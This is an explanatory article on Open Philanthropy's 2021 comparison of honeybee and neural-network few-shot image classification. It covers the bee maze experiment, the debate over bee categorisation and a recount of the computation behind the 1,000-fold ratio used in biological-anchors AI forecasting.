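# Open Philanthropy's 2021 comparison of honeybees with machine learning

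## Why an AI forecast needed a comparison with bees

In March 2021 Eleni Shor, whom contemporaries cite as Guille Costa, published *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* The paper compares honeybees with an image-recognition network at sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. The bees and the network were broadly similar in accuracy, but by Shor's central estimate, a bee used about 1,000 times as much computation per picture as the network.

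Shor was then an intern at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis dates from December 2020 and the post from 4 March 2021. The post opens with a disclaimer that the conclusions don't necessarily reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

Open Philanthropy wanted to know when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted a long answer, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). The blogger Scott Alexander later called it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s, in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra released the draft in the forum post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), asking for feedback and warning that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".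 One assumption behind those numbers was that computing power is a fair basis for comparing AI models with animal brains, and Shor set out to test that assumption using honeybees.

### Computation, training and running

The unit of computation in this report is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a rate, as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Large numbers appear in the form 1e16, which means a 1 followed by sixteen zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

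A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has about 1e11 of them.

Training sets the network's parameters, which start out random. The network is given an example, such as a photograph, and produces a guess. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make a better guess more likely next time. This is repeated, often millions of times. Running the network means giving it a new photograph after training and reading off the answer.

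Training a network takes far more computation than running it once, because training involves a great many runs. Scott Alexander writes in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that training GPT-3 on the sort of computer that can run it would take tens to hundreds of years. Shor's factor of 1,000 applies only to running, since it compares the computation that a bee and an already trained network each use to classify one picture.

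### From a brain to a date

Cotra's biological anchors method uses the human brain as a starting point for estimating the year advanced AI might arrive. Cotra explained the reasoning in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI risk.

Cotra's forecast starts from the brain's computing power. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague, had estimated how powerful a computer would need to be to run the brain's "software" at human speed, if anyone had that software. Cotra used about 1e15 FLOP/s as the central figure.

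Cotra then estimated the size of a transformative model, meaning the FLOP/s needed to run it, at 1e16, ten times the brain. A transformative model wouldn't need every human ability, which might save an order of magnitude, but human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones, perhaps by two orders of magnitude, so the net adjustment is a factor of ten. Cotra's example is the camera, which is bulkier than an eye, costs more to make and has fewer megapixels. Solar panels are better than leaves at turning sunlight into energy but far more expensive to manufacture, so which design is better depends on what is measured.

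Cotra then extrapolated from existing networks to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that big. A larger model has more parameters, which require more data, and processing each piece of data takes computation. But it is hard to decide what counts as a piece of data. It could be a single word that a language model tries to predict, a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss, or, at the longest, an animal's whole life up to the point where it does or doesn't reproduce. Depending on the answer, training would take from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP.

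These are the "neural network anchors", which carry 65% of the weight in Cotra's forecast, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022), a visual guide to the report. Of the other anchors, one adds up the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another adds up the computation of every nervous system in evolutionary history.

Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford the training, projecting that computation would keep getting cheaper, that better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and that AI developers would spend more. The median estimate was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

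The step from brain to model is the weakest part of the forecast, and Cotra had little but judgement to base it on. If a model could do the same work as a brain with a thousandth of the computation, it would need fewer parameters and less data, and both would make training cost less. Nobody could check at human scale how much computation a model needs to match a brain, because no AI model of that size existed. Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that on these estimates the largest models were not yet even 1% as big as a human brain. Models considered large before 2020 were closer in size to a honeybee's brain, so an insect was the natural choice for testing whether an animal and a network of about the same size could do about the same things.

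### What Cotra had already said about insects

Cotra's report uses insects as evidence in two places. The first is in Part 1, where, according to Shor, Cotra supports the exchange rate by arguing that vision models are about as capable as bees at visual tasks and use a similar amount of computation. For this, Cotra cites Rigosi, Wiederman and O'Carroll (2017), a study of how finely the bee's retina resolves detail. That resolution affects what a bee can see, but it does not show what a bee can learn to do with what it sees.

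Cotra also compared a honeybee with a model that plays the computer game StarCraft. The model uses about as much computation as a honeybee, and Cotra found the two about equally impressive. Alexander didn't know what to make of this. He asked, "Impressive at what?" and suggested multiplayer games and stinging people as possible answers.

The complaint is fair, and something Cotra told Filan strengthens it. Asked why one shouldn't simply extrapolate from what AI could do in past decades, Cotra replied that people can't agree on what to put on the vertical axis. Some see nearly everything solved, while others see a tiny fraction of jobs automated. Biological anchors were supposed to replace that argument with something more measurable. But if the exchange rate between brains and models depends on how impressive a bee seems next to a game-playing program, the same argument returns.

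The second appeal to insects is a sanity check in Part 4 of Cotra's report, which covers the final estimates and objections. Cotra calls the examination behind it cursory. If training a transformative model really took ten orders of magnitude more computation than estimated, current models should be nowhere near as capable as even a fruit fly, whose brain is 100 times smaller than a bee's. If it took ten orders of magnitude less, current models should be as capable as primates or large birds, and transformative AI might already have been affordable for years. Neither seemed to be the case, so Cotra thought it fairly unlikely that the estimates were off by several orders of magnitude.

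A reader asked whether this check assumed a particular relation between the size of a network and the compute needed to train it. Cotra said yes. The check tests whether the report's estimate of the required model size could be badly wrong, given the report's own scaling assumptions.

That makes it possible to see how coarse the check is. In Cotra's central case the amount of data grows as roughly the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. The cost of processing each piece of data grows in proportion to the size of the model, so the total training cost grows as about the 1.8 power:

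training computation ∝ size × size^0.8 = size^1.8

Ten orders of magnitude in training computation then correspond to 10 / 1.8, or between five and six, orders of magnitude in model size. An error that big would be hard to miss, but someone comparing software with insects by general impression could easily miss an error of a factor of 100 or 1,000 in model size, which would still change the forecast.

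Shor replaced the impression with a measurement. Cotra had taken models and animals with similar computation and asked which was more capable. Shor instead looked for a network about as accurate as the bees on a similar task, then compared how much computation each used. If Cotra's reasoning applied to insects, the network should need about as much as the bee, or somewhat more, to allow for human designs being less efficient than evolved ones. Shor estimated that the network used less.

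Applying the result to humans requires a further assumption that the ratio between a bee and a small network also holds between a person and a very large network. No experiment on bees can establish this.

### Why few-shot image classification

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the choice of task. Shor uses arithmetic to show how a poor choice can mislead. A computer can add two six-digit numbers with one FLOP. A person needs a couple of seconds, during which the brain performs roughly a couple of quadrillion FLOP. By this measure, the brain is quadrillions of times less efficient than a desktop computer, but that ratio is no help in estimating how much computation a transformative model would need.

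Shor wanted a task with some bearing on transformative AI and picked few-shot image classification. In ordinary image classification, a network learns from many labelled pictures. ImageNet, a standard collection, has thousands for each label. In the few-shot version, the network gets only a handful for each label. Shor's example uses six labelled photographs: two of cats, two of lambs and two of pigs. The classifier has to assign one of these three labels to a seventh photograph. Researchers call this a three-way two-shot problem. An "n-way k-shot" problem has n categories and k examples of each.

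Meta-learning, or learning how to learn new tasks efficiently, connects few-shot classification to transformative AI. A model that was very good at meta-learning could pick up whatever tasks turned out to matter. Six photographs are too few to learn about cats, lambs and pigs in the usual way, so a classifier that succeeds must either learn well from very little data or apply what it knows from related problems. Shor therefore uses few-shot accuracy as a stand-in for meta-learning ability.

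A high score can also come from prior knowledge. A classifier that had already memorised thousands of cats would do well on the six photographs without showing that it was good at learning. A network's builders can control for this fairly easily because they choose its training data, but it is harder to control for in bees because nobody knows how much knowledge they have inherited through evolution.

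Testing animals only on tasks their ancestors never had to do might avoid this problem, but there would be no reason to expect their brains to do those tasks efficiently, just as there is no reason to expect human brains to add six-digit numbers efficiently.

Shor thinks few-shot image classification strikes a reasonable balance between natural and artificial tasks. The categories are artificial enough that bees are unlikely to know much about them in advance, but recognising things by sight is natural enough that bees shouldn't be extremely inefficient at it. Shor presents this as a subjective impression and calls it debatable. The meaning of the ratio depends more on this judgment than on any other. If the task is less natural for bees than Shor thinks, part of the factor of 1,000 reflects a brain doing something it isn't built for, as in the arithmetic case. If it's more natural, the bees'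 accuracy is weaker evidence of their ability to learn.

Shor concedes that the theoretical case for the task is not very strong and says the main reason for using it is practical, since researchers in both machine learning and bee vision study it. Both fields had published accuracies for tests that looked roughly alike, which is rare. The bees' accuracy comes from a maze experiment, and the network's comes from a standard set of small photographs.

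### One task out of many

The post therefore measures one visual task. Shor describes it as among the most difficult that bees can perform, based on literature on bee vision that Shor found by following citations from two review articles, not by a systematic search. Shor notes that bees' range of behaviour is vast, and did not measure how they navigate, communicate or control their bodies in flight, none of which the network in the comparison can do.

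Later summaries can make the comparison seem broader than it was. Karnofsky introduces the post as an attempt "to compare AI and honeybee capabilities" and reports that AI systems seem to manage the most impressive capabilities that Shor could identify in bees. He limits the claim to what Shor could identify, but readers could take the plural "capabilities" to mean that Shor surveyed what bees can do. Shor looked at several feats in the bee literature but based the estimate of 1,000 on only one.

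## How accurately bees and a neural network classify images

Shor's estimate is based on an experiment in a glasshouse at the Australian National University, where Shaowu Zhang, Mandyam Srinivasan, Hong Zhu and Jason Wong trained honeybees to match pictures in a maze. Their 2004 paper, *Grouping of visual objects by honeybees*, reports that the bees picked the right picture out of four about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

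### The maze

Zhang and colleagues printed sixteen colour pictures on discs 18 cm across: four star-shaped flowers, four roughly circular flowers, four plant stems and four landscapes. They divided the pictures into four sets, each containing one of each kind.

A bee entering the maze came to a sample picture and flew through a hole in its centre into a second chamber. Through a transparent film, it could see four more pictures on the far wall of a third chamber. Each had a tube in the centre, and the tube in the matching picture led to sugar solution. The researchers recorded which tube the bee landed on first. Biologists call this kind of experiment matching to sample.

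The researchers trained the bees with only the first set, so the right answer was always an exact copy of the sample. Every ten minutes, or about two visits per bee, they changed the sample and shuffled the four pictures. Testing began on the third day of training, when each bee had made about 80 rewarded visits.

| What the bee had to find | Pictures on the far wall | Visits | Bees | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
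| An exact copy of the sample | Set 1 (the training pictures) | 1,132 | 19 | 60% |
| An exact copy of the sample | Set 2 | 797 | 14 | 62% |
| An exact copy of the sample | Set 3 | 383 | 12 | 61% |
| Another picture of the same kind | Set 2 | 262 | 10 | about 60% |
| Another picture of the same kind | Set 3 | 256 | 10 | about 60% |
| Another picture of the same kind | Set 4 | 281 | 10 | about 60% |

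In the last three rows, the sample came from set 1, so a bee that had just seen the training landscape had to find a different landscape. The 2004 paper shows these results only as graphs, from which Shor estimated "about 60%". The bees significantly preferred the right kind of picture for each of the four kinds of sample. Set 4 gives the cleanest result because the bees had already seen sets 2 and 3 in the exact-copy tests.

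The researchers also checked whether the bees had easier ways of finding the sugar. When all the pictures were identical and the feeder was hidden behind one of them, the bees chose at random, so they weren't smelling the sugar. They also weren't going back to wherever the last reward had been. In tests with the training pictures, they returned to a previously rewarded picture on 15% to 20% of visits, close to the 13% expected if their mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong pictures. Bees could also match coloured pictures to grey versions of them, so they weren't relying on colour alone.

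For days the bees had found sugar only behind an identical picture, and nobody had trained them to match by category. In the category tests, which had no identical pictures, they chose another picture of the same kind about as often as they had chosen exact copies. Shor found this more impressive than the 60% figure itself.

The bees' accuracy is harder to interpret because they were rewarded during the tests. Bees that find no sugar may stop coming, so the researchers left the feeder behind the right picture. On set 4 each bee made about 28 visits, or roughly seven for each kind of sample. A bee that found sugar behind the new landscape by chance could have gone back there the next time it saw the old landscape, without noticing any resemblance. Zhang and colleagues kept each test to ten minutes, put at least 40 minutes of ordinary training between tests, and concluded that the bees had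 not learned during the tests. Shor thinks they might have learned something. Accuracy on each bee's first visit would help settle the question, but the researchers pooled each bee's choices.

### Why not faces or paintings?

Shor considered three other experiments. In 1996 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to tell symmetrical shapes from asymmetrical ones. The bees were right about 85% of the time, but the task was much easier than standard image benchmarks. In 2005 Adrian Dyer and colleagues showed that bees could tell human faces apart. That wasn't a few-shot test, and the bees may have memorised particular images, since the researchers didn't use different photographs of the same person. In 2013 Wen Wu and colleagues trained bees to distinguish Monet's paintings from Picasso's, using only a few examples. Shor called this a very strong candidate but preferred the maze experiment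 because its pictures were more like the ones used in machine learning.

### The network

For the neural network, Shor used Papers With Code, a website that listed benchmark results, and chose CIFAR-FS, a benchmark with images about as coarse as the bees' view of the pictures. It has 100 categories of 600 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers usually train a model on 64 of the categories, adjust it using 16 and test it on the remaining 20, according to *Slot Attention-based Feature Filtering for Few-Shot Learning* (2025). Shor used results for the five-way one-shot version, in which the model gets one labelled photograph from each of five unfamiliar categories.

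Shor picked a model from Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues' *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (2019). The first part of the model, ResNet-12, is a 12-layer convolutional network, which scans an image for small patterns. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers called features. The second part, a linear classifier, draws boundaries between the features of the five labelled examples, with as wide a margin as possible, and labels the new photograph according to which side it falls on. Training adjusts ResNet-12 so that its features will separate categories it has never seen.

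This model was right 72.8% of the time. Most of its accuracy seems to come from the features. Lee and colleagues also combined ResNet-12 with a simpler method, which picks the category whose example has the most similar features. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites their accuracy for that combination as 72.2%.

Shor chose the model because it had the lowest accuracy on the list in December 2020, and so was closest to the bees. By the time the post appeared in March 2021, the list included a couple of closer models, but Shor didn't redo the analysis. The best model on the list was already about 90% accurate. In 2026, Miao, Talavera and colleagues reported 84.3% accuracy in *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification*, the best of the eight methods they compared. They trained their model only on the benchmark's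 own training photographs, but gave it depth information from another, ready-made model.

Networks far smaller than ResNet-12 do worse than bees. *ALPINE* (2026) reports one-shot results for networks with 22,000 to 50,000 parameters, and the best scored 41%. ResNet-12 has about 12 million parameters, so a network as accurate as the bees is probably between these sizes. If so, it would need less computation than ResNet-12, and Shor's choice of model understates the bee's disadvantage.

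### Four choices against five

The bees chose among four pictures, while the network had the harder task of choosing among five categories. To adjust for this, Shor imagined a classifier made of separate yes/no detectors, one per category, all with the same error rate. On this model, 60% accuracy with four choices corresponds to about 55% with five.

The following reconstruction gives nearly the same answer, though Shor's own formula may differ. Suppose each detector is wrong with probability *e*. If several detectors say yes, the classifier picks one of those categories at random, and if none does, it picks at random from all *n*. Its accuracy is then:

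accuracy = (1 − e) × [1 − (1 − e)^n] / (n × e) + e × (1 − e)^(n−1) / n

The first term covers cases where the right detector gives a positive result, and the second covers cases where every detector gives a negative one. An error rate of 0.21 gives an accuracy of 60% with four categories and 54% with five.

A cruder model, in which the bee either knows the answer or guesses, gives a slightly higher figure. To score 60% with four choices, the bee must know the answer 47% of the time, so it would score 57% with five choices. The conversion therefore isn't a big source of error.

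The bees scored about 55% against the network's 73%, a sizeable gap. In the detector model, the network's score corresponds to an error rate of about 0.11, roughly half the bees'. Shor calls the two broadly comparable because the bees' pictures were probably harder to classify.

Some bees may have done much better than the average, and as well as the network. The 2004 paper gives individual results for two bees, which chose correctly on 26 and 29 of 34 visits with set 4, or 76% and 85%. The network's equivalent with four choices would be about 77%. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two bees with 34 choices each, and the same table has a misprint (it gives 27 correct choices out of 28 as 0.71).

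### How similar the tasks were

Shor estimated that each of a bee's eyes has a resolution of about 100 by 100 pixels. The pictures filled only part of the view from the second chamber, where the bees probably made their choice, so a bee would have seen each one at about 20 by 20 pixels. That is about 400 pixels, compared with 1,024 in a CIFAR-FS photograph. The two kinds of flower also looked similar, and a star is easy to mistake for a circle at that resolution.

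When a reader asked whether images this coarse could be classified at all, Shor pointed to the networks scoring about 90% on CIFAR-FS. Those images are 32 by 32 pixels, so the scores don't show how accurately 20 by 20 images can be classified.

Shor attributes most of the bees' mistakes to blur, and the exact-copy tests are the best evidence for this. Finding an identical picture should be easy, but the bees succeeded only about 60% of the time. They did no worse when they had to match by category, so something other than the difficulty of the categories must have limited their accuracy.

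It could also have been motivation. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, suggested in a comment that bees sometimes just want to do something else. They might recognise the right picture 90% of the time and fly to it only 60% of the time. For that to be true, the bees would have had to ignore the sample and land at random on about 46% of visits:

0.54 × 90% + 0.46 × 25% ≈ 60%

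That seems a lot for bees that kept returning for sugar, but the published results can't rule it out. Moving the pictures closer would help distinguish blur from low motivation, since accuracy should rise if blur is the problem and stay about the same if motivation is. If Shah is right, the bees belong with the best networks on Shor's list, and comparing them with the least accurate one was unfair.

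The breadth of the tests differs too, and this worries me more than the pixels would worry most readers of the post.

Miao and colleagues averaged their network's accuracy over 1,000 randomly drawn five-way problems, as is usual for this benchmark. The bees' score comes from a single four-way problem with sixteen pictures, and it might have been very different with four other categories.

### How many examples each one needed

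Shor judged that the bees needed far fewer examples than the network to reach a given performance. A bee had about 80 rewarded visits, with the same four pictures, before testing. The standard CIFAR-FS training set has 38,400 photographs. Miao and colleagues went through their training photographs 1,000 times and then gave the model 10,000 practice problems, over 100 times the number of visits a bee had.

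After 80 visits, a bee had seen the same picture many times, so "one-shot" can only mean that it had seen one picture of each kind. Shor guessed that bees need the repetition to understand the task rather than to learn the pictures. The exact-copy tests support this, because bees matched the unfamiliar pictures in sets 2 and 3 as well as the ones they had trained on. But in the category tests, the sample always came from the familiar first set, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bee can match by category from a picture it is seeing for the first time, as the network must.

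The bees also had advantages before training began. Evolution had shaped their visual system, and the hive in the glasshouse had a second entrance leading outdoors, so the bees could have seen plenty of real flowers and horizons. Shor doubts that seeing them helped much, since the pictures showed things from angles unusual for a bee and the bees were no better with flowers than with the other categories. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the categories were innate or learned.

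Initial training on images makes networks much more accurate. On MiniImageNet, a similar benchmark, Miao and colleagues' model scored 30% in five-way one-shot tests without this training and 69% after an ordinary version of it. Guessing gives 20%. If evolution did for bees what this training does for networks, counting only the bees' 80 visits leaves out most of what produced their ability. Shor's intuition is that a bee's learning during its life resembles the way GPT-3 picks up a task from examples in its prompt, after training has finished.

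### Categories or simple cues

Some researchers doubt that bees recognise categories at all. The best known is Adrian Horridge, who worked at the same university as Zhang and Srinivasan and had published with both. He writes that "bees detect coincidences of cues, not patterns." Horridge (2009), in *What Does the Honeybee See?*, argues that a bee learns a few simple cues in each part of its view, such as the amount of dark area, the average direction of the edges, or whether edges radiate from a centre. On this account, a bee accepts an unfamiliar picture because it detects those cues and nothing unexpected.

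Horridge counts his joint work with Zhang and Srinivasan among the mistakes. In 1992 the three concluded that bees perceive both the overall shape of a pattern and its details, but Horridge now calls "global perception" a cover for ignorance. One of his complaints is that bees in those experiments had ten minutes per test, long enough for a second visit on each side, so they could improve during the test. He repeated some related experiments with shorter tests and with barriers that made the bees stop and look from a fixed distance, and the bees no longer responded to illusory edges.

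The 2004 maze experiment, which Horridge doesn't cite, also had ten-minute tests with about two visits per bee. But Horridge says the extra visits added a few points to borderline scores, whereas the bees in the maze scored 35 points above chance.

The argument about cues is stronger. The landscapes were dimmer than all the other pictures, at 86 to 89 lux compared with 96 to 113. A bee that recognised landscapes by their dimness and otherwise guessed among the other three pictures would be right every time the sample was a landscape and a third of the time when it wasn't, or 50% of the time overall. The real bees did more than this, because their choices differed significantly between all four kinds of sample. But dimness alone could still account for most of the difference between the 25% expected from guessing and the bees' 60%.

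Zhang and colleagues concede much of this. They suggest that the bees combined simple features with properties such as the horizon in a landscape or the symmetry of a circular flower, and say the bees needn't have had any concept of a flower or a landscape. But they reject the idea that the bees couldn't tell pictures of the same kind apart. In a separate two-choice maze, bees learned to distinguish pairs from the same category, choosing correctly 63% to 78% of the time. Benard, Stach and Giurfa (2006) say that in most experiments of this kind the bees could clearly distinguish the patterns they treated alike, so it seems appropriate to call the behaviour categorisation. Horridge thinks it is illogical to require that the bees can distinguish the patterns, since what belongs in a category depends on how the animal uses it.

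Results from a computer model suggest that both sides may be partly right. Roper, Fernando and Chittka (2017), in *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors*, simulated a bee brain with eight inputs, each responding to the direction of edges over a large part of the view. The inputs fed one layer of simulated cells in the mushroom bodies, paired brain structures important for learning and memory. The version that combined both eyes failed on the same spiral and octagonal patterns as real bees, scoring 53% and 57% to the bees' 54% and 56%. Unlike bees, it could not tell two patterns from their mirror images. Much of the bees' ability to generalise could therefore come from very simple circuitry, at least for black-and-white patterns of bars and spirals.

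Shor's comparison depends more on whether the features bees use would work on other categories than on whether a bee has a concept of a landscape, since ResNet-12 classifies by features too. A bee that relies on horizons and circular outlines could score 60% in the maze and do much worse on CIFAR-FS, where the test categories weren't chosen to suit it.

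## How much computation each one uses

Shor got the factor of 1,000 by dividing about 2e10 FLOP for the bee by about 2e7 FLOP for the network. The bee's figure depends on guesses about biology that could be off by a factor of nearly 100 in either direction. The network's figure is easier to check because its designers published the layout of its layers. Adding up the computation in each layer gives 25 to 50 times Shor's estimate. With that correction, the bee uses about 20 to 40 times as much computation as the network, though the biology is uncertain enough that the bee might use less.

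### Counting FLOP in a brain

Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so Shor estimates how much computation a computer would need to simulate a bee's brain in enough detail to do what the bee does. The method comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith calls it the mechanistic method and describes the resulting numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

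The method focuses on the signals that pass between neurons, because what happens inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends. A simulation therefore needs computation mainly to work out the effect of each spike (a brief electrical pulse) when it arrives at a synapse (the junction between two neurons), and to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith also allows for learning, which Shor's formula leaves out.

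Carlsmith compares the mechanistic method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many a new one needs. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better designer might manage with fewer. Similarly, the method gives an amount of computation that should be enough to imitate a bee, but a more efficient program might do the bee's job with much less, just as doing a sum takes far less computation than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. So a network that needs less computation than the simulated bee isn't necessarily better than the bee at anything.

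### The bee's 2e10 FLOP

Shor took the number of neurons (a million) and synapses (a billion) from a 2001 review by Randolf Menzel and Martin Giurfa. For everything else, Shor used the middle of Carlsmith's ranges for human neurons, while being very uncertain whether bee neurons are similar enough:

synapses: 1e9 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP per spike = 3e9 FLOP/s

firing decisions: 1e6 neurons × 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron = 1e10 FLOP/s

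whole brain: 1.3e10 FLOP/s

Carlsmith estimates a spike rate of 0.1 to 1 per second, based mainly on how much spiking the brain's energy supply can support. He estimates that each spike requires 1 to 100 FLOP. One FLOP is enough if a spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, and 100 allows for more complicated effects.

Firing decisions account for about three quarters of the bee's total computation, and the amount depends on how detailed a model of a neuron needs to be. The units in artificial networks need about 1 FLOP per decision, so a neuron making 100 decisions per second needs 1e2 FLOP/s. Eugene Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 1e4 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which simulates the currents through the cell's membrane, needs about 1e6 FLOP/s. Shor's central estimate matches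 the figure for the Izhikevich model.

Shor then took a third of the total, about 4e9 FLOP/s, because the mushroom bodies contain about a third of the bee's neurons and Shor understood them to do most of the visual processing and learning.

The last input is time. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how long the bees took to choose, but about ten bees made two visits each in a ten-minute test, which leaves at most 30 seconds per visit. The choice itself must take less than that, and Shor "somewhat arbitrarily" settled on five seconds:

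4e9 FLOP/s × 5 s = 2e10 FLOP

### Recounting the network

For the network, Shor started from a published figure for ResNet-18, a related network with 18 layers, which needs about 5e8 FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Shor scaled this down in proportion to the number of layers and the area of the picture:

5e8 × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 2.7e7 FLOP

The post uses 122 instead of 112, which gives 2.3e7. Shor rounded this to 2e7, so the error hardly matters. Shor also said that working from the network's own description would probably be more accurate, but didn't know how to do it.

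The calculation is fairly short. The following count is new and is not in Shor's post. As Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, ResNet-12 has four blocks of three layers. The layers produce 64 channels in the first block, then 160, 320 and 640, where a channel is a map showing how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the picture. To compute one value in a new channel, a layer takes a patch of 3 by 3 positions from every incoming channel, multiplies each number by a parameter and adds up the results. The cost of a layer is therefore:

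multiply-adds = positions × 9 × channels in × channels out

After each block, the network halves the width and height of its maps. The second block, for example, works on 16 by 16 positions. Its first layer turns 64 channels into 160 and uses 256 × 9 × 64 × 160, or 2.4e7, multiply-adds. Each of the block's other two layers keeps the 160 channels and uses 5.9e7 multiply-adds.

| Block | Positions | Channels in | Channels out | Multiply-adds |
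|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 3 | 64 | 0.77e8 |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 64 | 160 | 1.42e8 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 160 | 320 | 1.47e8 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 320 | 640 | 1.47e8 |
| Total | | | | 5.1e8 |

The shortcuts that carry information past each block add about 2% to the computation. The linear classifier at the end adds almost nothing, since it has only 25 quantities to solve for with five labelled examples and five categories.

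Two published figures agree with this total. *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues, 2024) gives 5.25e8 multiply-adds for ResNet-12 on pictures of the same size. *NTK-Guided Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2024) lists 3.53e9 FLOP for ResNet-12 on another benchmark, whose pictures are usually 84 pixels square. That figure scales to 5.1e8 for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

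Shor's figure was too low because the two networks differ in more than their number of layers. ResNet-18 shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height before most of its layers process it, so those layers process a sixteenth as many positions. ResNet-12 runs its first block at full size, and its later blocks have more channels than ResNet-18's. On a picture of the same size, ResNet-12 needs about 12 times as much computation as ResNet-18, despite having fewer layers.

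The corrected ratio depends on how one counts a multiply-add. Computer vision papers often count it as one FLOP, which makes the network's total 5.1e8 and the ratio about 40. Carlsmith counts it as two, a multiplication and an addition. If the network's FLOP are counted the same way as the bee's, the network uses about 1e9 and the ratio is about 20.

Even a factor of 20 may overstate the network's advantage, because it compares a bee choosing between pictures with a network processing one picture. A network doing the maze task from scratch would have to process five pictures (the sample and the four choices), using about 5e9 FLOP, and the bee's 2e10 would be only four times as much. The benchmark lets the network process its labelled examples in advance, and Shor didn't count them. A bee may also remember pictures from earlier visits, but it still has to look at the wall to find out where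 each one is.

### How far the biology can move the ratio

Putting the low and high ends of Carlsmith's ranges into Shor's formula gives the following ratios, still assuming that a third of the brain works for five seconds:

| Carlsmith's values | Whole bee brain | Bee, per choice | Ratio, network at 2e7 FLOP (Shor) | Ratio, network at 5.1e8 FLOP | Ratio, network at 1e9 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
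| Low | 2e8 FLOP/s | 3e8 FLOP | 17 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Central | 1.3e10 FLOP/s | 2e10 FLOP | 1,000 | 40 | 20 |
| High | 1.1e12 FLOP/s | 2e12 FLOP | 90,000 | 3,600 | 1,800 |

With Shor's figure for the network, the bee uses more computation throughout the range. This gave Shor some confidence, because even Carlsmith's lowest estimates left the bee about an order of magnitude less efficient. With the recounted figure, the bee is more efficient at the low end. The values are unlikely to all be at the same end at once, so the true uncertainty is probably narrower than the table suggests. But a ratio of 20 is much less secure than a ratio of 1,000, because one or two moderate errors in the bee's favour would cancel it.

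Such an error is easiest to find in the estimate for firing decisions. Shor's formula recalculates many times a second whether a neuron should fire, although the neuron fires only about once every three seconds. Carlsmith mentions an estimate by Rahul Sarpeshkar that seems to count 1,200 FLOP for each spike and none between spikes. On that basis, a million bee neurons would need about 4e8 FLOP/s for their firing decisions instead of 1e10, and the ratio would fall from 20 to about 5.

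There is also evidence that neurons are far more complicated than Shor assumed. David Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2020 that they needed a seven-layer network to predict the output of a detailed model of one neuron from the cerebral cortex. Carlsmith calculates that this network uses about 2e10 FLOP/s, more than Shor's estimate for an entire bee. If every bee neuron were that complicated, a bee's brain would need 2e16 FLOP/s, 20 times Cotra's central estimate for a human brain. Carlsmith doesn't treat the result as strong evidence, partly because a smaller network might predict the output equally well. Bees also have no cerebral cortex, so their neurons may differ from the one modeled.

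An error in the neuron count would matter more than one in the synapse count. Doubling the neurons raises the bee's total by about three quarters, while doubling the synapses raises it by about a quarter. Neither error could change the ratio by a factor of ten unless the 2001 counts were badly wrong.

Bee neurons may also fire more often than human ones. Shor mentions evidence that smaller animals perceive faster changes, which suggests a higher spike rate. At 1 spike per second instead of 0.3, the bee's total would rise by about half. A harder problem is that some invertebrate neurons also release their chemical signals continuously, without spiking, as Carlsmith notes, and a formula that counts spikes leaves this out. If a tenth of the bee's synapses worked this way and each needed 1 FLOP per millisecond, they alone would require 1e11 FLOP/s, about eight times Shor's total for the whole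 brain.

Shor counted only the mushroom bodies, but other parts of the bee's brain also help it see and choose. According to MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, signals from the eyes first pass through the optic lobes. Some then go to the mushroom bodies and some go directly to the protocerebrum, a central region that may assess whether to approach. The simplest model MaBouDi and colleagues found that chose between colours as bees do needed both routes, and they concluded that the mushroom bodies can't be the only system involved in the decision. The optic lobes also do much of what ResNet-12 does. Including them would raise the ratio by at most a factor of three, because the whole brain is only three times what Shor counted.

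However, Shor counted all of the mushroom bodies, and probably only part of their activity is involved in matching pictures. Roper and colleagues simulated a very simple bee brain that did about as well as real bees on some patterns. Photographs of landscapes are harder than black-and-white bars, so this doesn't show how much of the brain the maze requires. If the task used only 5% of the mushroom bodies' capacity, the bee and the network would both use about 1e9 FLOP.

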